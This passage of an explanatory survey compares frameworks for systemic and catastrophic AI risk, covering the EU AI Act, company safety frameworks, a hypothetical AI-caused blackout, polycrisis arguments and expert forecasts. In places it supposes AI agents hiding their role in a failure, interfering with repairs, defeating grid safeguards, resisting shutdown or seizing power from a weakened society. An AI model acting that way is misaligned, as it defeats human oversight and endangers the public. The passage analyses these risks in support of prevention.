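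Their analysis of prevention covers individuals, institutions and international bodies. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. A government that subsidizes and inspects AI could have the same conflict of interest.

This approach is of little help in judging how likely each scenario is. One probable scenario can matter more than three improbable ones, and Avin and colleagues accept that a remedy's usefulness against several dangers does not by itself determine its priority. Weaponized AI is the only form of AI among the eight scenarios they classify. Failures among ordinary AI agents could fit the framework only if they disrupted something like food or water for most of the world.

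Arnscheidt and colleagues object that much research on global catastrophe treats "risk" as another word for "hazard". A list of hazards such as asteroids, pandemics and rogue AI doesn't explain why they would do so much damage. Their framework combines hazards with vulnerability and amplification. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. The hazard was one stuck ship, and the damage was so large because a great deal of trade passes through that narrow canal.

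They add latent risk, which does no harm until conditions change. If countries cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and a war later stopped the spraying, the planet would warm very quickly. The danger would exist from the day the spraying started, although nobody would notice it. Skills lost to automation are another latent risk.

In their view, closer connections, less diversity and greater reliance on technology have made the world more vulnerable. All three trends continue partly because they have large benefits. Governments could respond by keeping backups of critical infrastructure, dividing it into parts that can work separately, and setting up a central office responsible for risk.

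Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that a focus on systems can hide who is responsible. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, 78 companies and states have produced the fuels behind more than 70 percent of all carbon dioxide emissions to date, and a handful of companies lead the development of AI. Persuading these few states and companies may be easier than making the whole world more resilient.

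The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) tries to join the two approaches with a formula from national security, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. AI can raise all three at once, and raising each by half would more than triple the risk. But the formula fits attacks better than accidents because, taken literally, it assigns no risk to a fragile power grid that nobody threatens.

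### "Systemic risk" in European law

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from economists and engineers. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread widely through the companies that build products on the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

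This definition of systemic risk can cover a model that could help one person make a biological weapon, even if no market or network breaks down, but it may not cover a thousand small models that together make a power grid unstable.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out a voluntary way for companies to comply. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.) CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. According to a statement by the experts who led the drafting, published in *AI Act Documents*, the duties it covers apply only to providers of the most advanced models, such as OpenAI's o3 at the time. The Code names four risks that these companies must assess:

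- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

The Code also requires companies to look for other risks, such as major accidents and threats to infrastructure, the environment and economic security. It lists collusion, poor coordination and conflict with other AI systems as possible sources of risk. But each company assesses only its own model, and may be unable to find out how that model will behave alongside a competitor's.

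Hacker and colleagues consider the law too narrow because older and smaller models can also do widespread damage, especially inside critical infrastructure. A model can also lose its "most advanced" status when a better one appears, even if just as many hospitals still use it. They accept that lawmakers may want to spare small companies from costly duties. They propose defining systemic risk broadly and then deciding separately which companies must address it. This would be clearer than the present law, which implies that only the most advanced models can cause systemic harm.

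The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents have a similar gap. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, but a blackout that ended after twelve hours might not count as irreversible. If someone died in the blackout, the company would have ten days to report it.

### What companies' own frameworks cover

Since 2023, several leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will test their most advanced models and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of these frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced hacking and autonomous behavior. In 2025, several companies added manipulation, misalignment or models' ability to copy themselves. A few cover large-scale discrimination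 or child sexual exploitation.

Companies' promised responses to a dangerous model also vary, from deleting it to only pausing its development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Meta's framework 25 percent for its coverage of known risks. Meta included cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but left out loss of control.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not list failures involving many AI systems among its main areas of risk. These failures overlap somewhat with the risks it does list, since a model that cannot hack a power grid is also less able to start a cascade of failures there. But an agent could pass every test for weapons, hacking and autonomy and still contribute to a market crash by selling shares at the same moment as a million copies of itself.

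This gap is understandable, because companies can test a model in their own laboratories but have little information about the other agents it will meet or the power grids and markets it will affect. Even so, a developer could run thousands of copies of a model in a simulated market before releasing it, and check whether they all react to bad news in the same way. A regulator or an industry body would probably have to organize the same test for agents from different companies.

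### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Cause | Unit of analysis | Speed | Threshold of harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, as in banking and engineering | Any shock, shared fault or slow decline | A network or institution | Seconds to decades | The system stops doing its job | Past failures, simulations | Spare capacity, variety, barriers, fallbacks |
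| Carlsmith | AI that seeks power in unintended ways | AI systems and humanity as a whole | Fast or gradual, by 2070 | Nearly everyone permanently loses power | Argument and personal probabilities | Control of AI's goals, abilities and circumstances |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Misuse, racing, accidents, rogue AI | People, organizations and AI systems | Sudden or gradual | No fixed number | Past disasters, early AI failures, imagined scenarios | Regulation, audits, liability, safety research |
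| Avin and colleagues | Any threat to a critical system | Systems that people need to survive | Depends on how the damage spreads | Danger to most of humanity | Research on each system, hypothetical scenarios | Protection against several threats at once |
| Arnscheidt and colleagues | Hazards that meet vulnerabilities | The global system | Sudden or gradual | Roughly a tenth of humanity dead | Theory and past disruptions | Fewer hazards, more resilience |
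| EU AI Act and *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Abilities of the most advanced models | One general-purpose model | Often fast | A "significant" impact on the EU market | Model tests, incident reports | Legal duties for the model's provider |
| Company safety frameworks | Dangerous abilities or behavior | One company's model | Mostly sudden | Each company sets its own | Model tests | Safeguards, or pausing or deleting the model |

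The differences in evidence probably cause the most disagreement. Engineers can study hundreds of blackouts, but nobody has observed an existential catastrophe. People who trust only track records will therefore find Carlsmith's probabilities too speculative to act on. Others may reply that even a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts, on average, to about 80 million deaths, roughly as many as in the Second World War. This is a good reason to take small probabilities seriously, but it doesn't make an unstable estimate more accurate.

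The frameworks can also lead to opposite policies. A government trying to avoid correlated failure might want twenty independent companies to develop advanced models instead of one. But Carlsmith treats a larger number of developers as a danger, because the least careful of them may cause the disaster. If each company had an independent 1 percent chance of releasing an AI that escapes human control, the chance that at least one of twenty would do so would be about 18 percent. A government could reduce the conflict by encouraging variety among the simpler models that run everyday services and strictly limiting the few most capable ones.

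### One blackout, two frameworks

Suppose a country uses 40 gigawatts (GW) of electricity on a winter evening and has another 3 GW in reserve. AI agents from several companies manage two million home batteries, each of which can draw 5 kilowatts. All the agents use forecasts bought from the same service. That evening, the service wrongly predicts that power will be very expensive overnight, so the agents all start charging the batteries at once. Demand rises by 10 GW, far more than the reserve. Power stations disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole country loses power. The phone network soon fails too, and engineers need two days to restore power.

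Carlsmith's framework would exclude this blackout. The battery agents make plans, but they do not outperform the best humans at anything that brings power, and none of them was trying to gain control. His argument still gives investigators reason to ask whether any AI system caused the blackout on purpose, hid its role or interfered with the repairs. Carlsmith points out that an AI could take over an automated grid more easily than one that needs human workers. If the grid also had a much more capable AI in its control room, engineers who never asked these questions might put a dangerous system back in charge when they restored power.

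However, his framework would not lead them to the shared forecast or the small reserve. The framework of Arnscheidt and colleagues works better for that. In that framework, the false forecast was the hazard. The grid was vulnerable because all the agents relied on one service and the reserve covered only 30 percent of the batteries. The damage grew as power stations disconnected and the phones failed. If the staff had not restarted the grid by hand since software took over the job, that may also have been a latent risk.

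If the agents had been split evenly among four forecasting services and one service had been wrong, demand would have risen by only 2.5 GW and there would have been no blackout. Random delays before charging and regular practice in restarting the grid would also have helped.

But these remedies work only if the agents do not work against them. An agent trying to cause a blackout might change its own delay, or wait for an evening when operators had already used the reserve. Arnscheidt and colleagues could treat such an agent as another hazard, but their framework includes no method for recognizing one, so engineers would have to test the agents directly. The framework also makes it easy to overlook who allowed two million batteries to depend on one forecast.

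The blackout would be a serious systemic failure and could kill people who depend on heating or medical equipment, but it would be far from a global catastrophe. Under Avin and colleagues' test, it lacks a way to spread to most of the world. A failure could spread that widely if fifty countries used the same battery software, but a false forecast for a single country would not trigger it.

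## Could systemic harm from AI become a global catastrophe?

If a false forecast blacked out one country, the rest of the world could send engineers and food. A global catastrophe would have to harm most of the world, and an existential catastrophe would also have to do permanent damage. Some researchers think several harms from AI could combine to cause such a catastrophe, even if no single one could.

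### Harms that worsen one another

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) divides the argument into three claims: AI will cause several separate harms; these harms will interact and do much more damage together than they would separately; and the combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

His list of harms includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Some of these already happen without AI. In 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service, at a cost of £92 million.

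Bales assumes that in the coming decades no single government or company will dominate the world, and that change will be fast but people will still be able to follow it and respond, at least with the help of AI tools. Bales also assumes that AI agents will become common but that none will be insatiable, unlike the imaginary machine that conquers the world to make more paperclips. Someone who finds a rogue superintelligence far-fetched could therefore still accept the first two claims.

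He argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, much as NASA's engineers study how a space mission could fail without predicting that it will. He deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, such as better computer security, and concentrates on interactions that increase harm. But some interactions would reduce it. For example, a dramatic accident could lead to strict rules that prevent other harms. His paper therefore can't establish whether the harmful interactions would outweigh the helpful ones.

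### Two interactions step by step

Bales's main mechanism is that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others. For instance, disinformation can prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong, and people who can afford private hospitals may not notice that the public ones are failing.

One way systemic harm from AI could become a catastrophe is by exhausting the capacity to repair it. Suppose a country's computer specialists can restore the systems of ten hospitals a week after cyberattacks, and criminals using AI increase the attacks from eight to 12 a week. The waiting list then grows by two hospitals a week and reaches 20 after ten weeks. If a faulty AI update then disables another hospital, it has to wait two weeks for help. Before the attacks increased, specialists could have started work almost immediately.

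COVID-19 is good evidence that this can happen. Bales notes that the pandemic, at its worst, left Britain's health service with little spare capacity for anything else. But companies also developed vaccines within a year, so an emergency can increase a society's capacity as well as use it up. In the example, 30 percent more specialists could repair 13 hospitals a week, and the waiting list would shrink.

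The other interaction starts with unemployment. Bales draws on work by Peter Turchin, who studies historical patterns of unrest, and by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In this scenario, AI replaces workers and inequality grows. More people then compete for a small number of elite positions, partly because life outside the elite has become harder. Most fail, and some try to overthrow the people in charge, with support from others who feel left behind. The conflict weakens the government, which then finds it harder to stop cyberattacks or regulate AI.

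Any of these steps might not happen. The same kind of shock can weaken one state and strengthen another. In the 1930s, mass unemployment helped the Nazis take power in Germany, but in the United States it led to the New Deal, which gave the government new ways to help people.

### Why the third claim needs its own argument

The first two claims could be true even if the third is false. Suppose five harms would each do 10 units of damage separately, or 50 in all, and their interactions triple the total to 150. If a catastrophe starts at 1,000 units, the total is still far below that threshold.

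Feedback could make the total damage much larger. If a harm first does 10 units of damage, and each round of feedback adds *r* times the damage added in the round before, the total approaches 10/(1 − *r*) when *r* is less than 1. This is 20 if *r* is 0.5 and 100 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the damage keeps growing until something stops it. Bales says feedback loops are especially worrying when they weaken slowly or not at all, but he does not estimate how strong they would be.

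Even enormous damage might not be permanent. Bales therefore adds three routes to an existential catastrophe, all of which he calls speculative, and he no longer holds to his starting assumptions when he describes them:

- A few people, companies or countries use AI to gain so much power that nobody can remove them.
- Competing groups hand most decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests or pursue crude targets, such as economic output. This closely resembles gradual disempowerment.
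- AI systems that seek power take over a society that is too weak to resist.

The first route is hard to square with the interactions, because exhaustion and unrest weaken governments, while a permanent dictatorship would have to be extremely strong. Bales replies that some states could weaken while others grow stronger, or that a weakened state could suffer a coup and then become powerful. Either could happen, but each adds a step to the argument. He also says only that extreme concentrations of power "might persist for a long time", which is a weaker claim than permanence, since a regime can last for decades and still end, as the Soviet Union did after 69 years.

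The first two claims still give some support to the third, because a society in several crises at once has fewer ways to prevent any of these outcomes.

### What would have to fail

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes economic and logistical disruption as one possible route to catastrophe. Financial trouble can limit production, failed deliveries can cause shortages, and communication problems can delay the response. AI adds to the danger if it makes these effects larger or leads many organizations to depend on the same models. But according to the paper, automation can also make an economy more resilient if there are good fallbacks.

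Suppose most supermarkets in a country use the same AI system to order food, and it sends trucks to the wrong places for a week. Shops run short, people hoard, and the hoarding makes the shortages worse. If the phones also fail, warehouses may still be full while drivers don't know where to go. The paper calls this a loss of coordination, in which a society still has the equipment and skills it needs but can't organize them.

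These harms could be terrible without being irreversible. The disruption could become a catastrophe for civilization only if people failed to prevent it or stop it in time. Civilization could collapse permanently only if the survivors also permanently lost the ability to rebuild with the remaining people, knowledge, equipment and institutions. The paper stresses that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Extinction would require even more, because people live in many places and some depend very little on modern infrastructure.

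The paper expresses the distinction as a formula:

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*)(1 − *Q*) + *P*(*E* without *C*)

Here *E* is an existential catastrophe, *C* is a catastrophe for civilization that AI helps to cause, and *Q* is the chance that people avoid every permanent outcome after *C* happens. The last term covers routes such as gradual disempowerment, which may not involve a disaster.

The paper gives no estimates, but suppose *C* has a probability of 4 percent, *Q* is 95 percent, and the last term is 1 percent. The total is then 1.2 percent, of which only 0.2 points come from disasters. Suppose better backup systems then prevent half of the disasters from which people would have recovered anyway, but none of the others. The chance of a disaster falls from 4 percent to 2.1 percent, but the existential risk is still 1.2 percent. Measures that work well against ordinary disruption may therefore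 do little to prevent the worst cases, and anyone who proposes them for that purpose needs to justify them separately.

### Recovery from past disasters

The historical record is the main reason to doubt that disruption would become permanent. Recent technical failures ended quickly. The Virginia data centers returned to the grid within half an hour, and Microsoft's users had their email back the next day. Much larger collapses in the past were regional. Baum (2018) lists the Akkadian Empire, the Old and New Kingdoms of Egypt, and the Maya civilization, whose languages millions of people still speak.

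The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, a far larger share than the tenth of humanity that often defines a global catastrophe. The encyclopedia article *Global catastrophic risk* cites Europe's survival as evidence that societies are fairly resilient. England's main institutions recovered within a few years, although its population took more than 250 years to do so. Parliament was meeting again by 1351, when it passed a law to hold down wages, which had risen because so many workers had died. In 1356, an English army captured the king of France.

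An important weakness of this test is that the plague killed people but left their fields, tools and mills intact, and most survivors already knew how to grow food. A failure of AI systems could instead leave people unharmed at first but stop the services that feed them.

The fall of the western Roman Empire is a closer comparison, because it involved a major loss of government, infrastructure and technology. The city of Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants at its height and did not reach that number again until the 1930s. Western Europe eventually recovered even from this loss, but it had help from scholars in Constantinople and Baghdad, who had preserved Greek books that it had lost.

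The historical record also could not include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write about it. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of future safety than it seems.

### Would recovery be harder now?

People who worry about collapse reply that a global failure would leave nobody outside to help. Neighbors can send crews and spare parts when one country's grid fails, but if fifty grids failed together, each country would need its own crews and they would all need the same parts. A large transformer can take two years or more to arrive even in normal times.

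People may also be unable to return to older methods. In 1347 most Europeans worked on the land, but in rich countries today only a few percent of workers do, and they rely on fuel, fertilizer and machines from elsewhere. If AI takes over more of this work, fewer people will know how to do it without AI.

Institutions could prepare for systemic harm from AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed ways to manage their dangers. It adds that institutions can improve and still fall behind if the danger grows faster than their ability to control it.

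However, dependence on modern systems is very uneven. About a quarter of the world's workers farm, many of them with few machines. They would suffer if trade and fertilizer supplies stopped, but many could keep growing food. Survivors would also have books, tools and scrap metal that medieval Europeans never had. The loss of outside help and old skills is therefore a good reason to expect a longer and deadlier disruption, but a much weaker reason to think it would be permanent.

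Little research exists to settle whether systemic harm from AI could become a global catastrophe. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe* argues that survivors might adapt and rebuild civilization, and that researchers have neglected what would happen to them. The claim that severe disruption would lead to permanent loss is the least supported part of the case for catastrophe.

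### When a crisis gives AI more control

Sudden and gradual harm combined might avoid part of this difficulty, because people could lose control permanently without losing their power stations or farms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a catastrophe could speed up disempowerment, and that dependence on AI could leave people with fewer ways to intervene.

Suppose a payment failure causes food shortages, and a government lets AI agents ration food and fuel for 90 days. The agents do it well, so the government renews their authority. After two years, the officials who used to do this work have found other jobs. When the next crisis comes, the government gives the agents control of transport too.

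How much control people take back between crises matters most. Suppose AI makes 20 percent of a government's important decisions and each crisis adds 15 percentage points. If officials take back 5 points after each crisis, AI will make 80 percent of the decisions after six crises. If they take back all 15, the share returns to 20 percent each time.

Temporary measures can last a long time. Britain introduced an income tax in 1799 to pay for a war, abolished it when peace came, and brought it back in 1842, supposedly for a few years. The tax still exists, but Parliament has to renew it every year and can change the rate, so a measure can last without people permanently losing control of it.

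Competition could make it harder to take control back from AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who describe fully automated companies that prefer to deal with each other because they are faster. A company that gave decisions back to its staff might then lose customers and suppliers as well as time.

All of this requires human decisions. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. In a crisis, though, people may have to decide within hours and may see no other way to get food to the shops.

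A weakened society would also be an easier target for an AI that sought power. Bales gives two reasons. Powerful people might already have given their AI systems a great deal of authority, so the systems would need less ability to seize the rest. A society in turmoil would also be slower to notice the danger and agree on what to do. The Federation of American Scientists warns that poor oversight of a powerful AI system is a vulnerability that could turn the system into a threat.

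A crisis could instead make people more wary of AI. Bales doubts that this would make up for the damage to society's ability to respond. That probably depends on the crisis. A blackout that people clearly blamed on AI might lead to strict limits, while a pandemic or a war might persuade them to rely on AI more.

### What experts expect

Expert surveys are of limited use for comparing these routes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognizes that people could lose control through gradual changes in the economy, culture and government, or through AI systems that undermine control. But it says that assessing such risks is much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

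Large surveys have often grouped human extinction with severe disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which between 41 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave more than a 10 percent chance to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. One version asked specifically about people's inability to control advanced AI, but none separated the two outcomes. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was still worth knowing whether most AI researchers were concerned.

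Saeri and colleagues did ask experts about separate risks. The experts thought five risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years, even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. These were dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. But the study's threshold for "catastrophic" was low. It put a permanent authoritarian regime in the same category as a million deaths, although Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such a regime might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths. The results are therefore weak evidence about which of these risks could become existential.

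The best evidence on how large AI disasters could be comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

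They thought a global catastrophe was much less likely. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Forecasters agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

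The gap between 62 percent and 1 to 5 percent suggests that experts expect most AI disasters to stay far below the scale of a global catastrophe. But 5 percent is a very high probability for a disaster on that scale, and these figures leave out any permanent loss of control that kills few people. The survey's closest question to that is about democracy. The median expert gives about a 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The question did not cover whether their citizens could later win democracy back.
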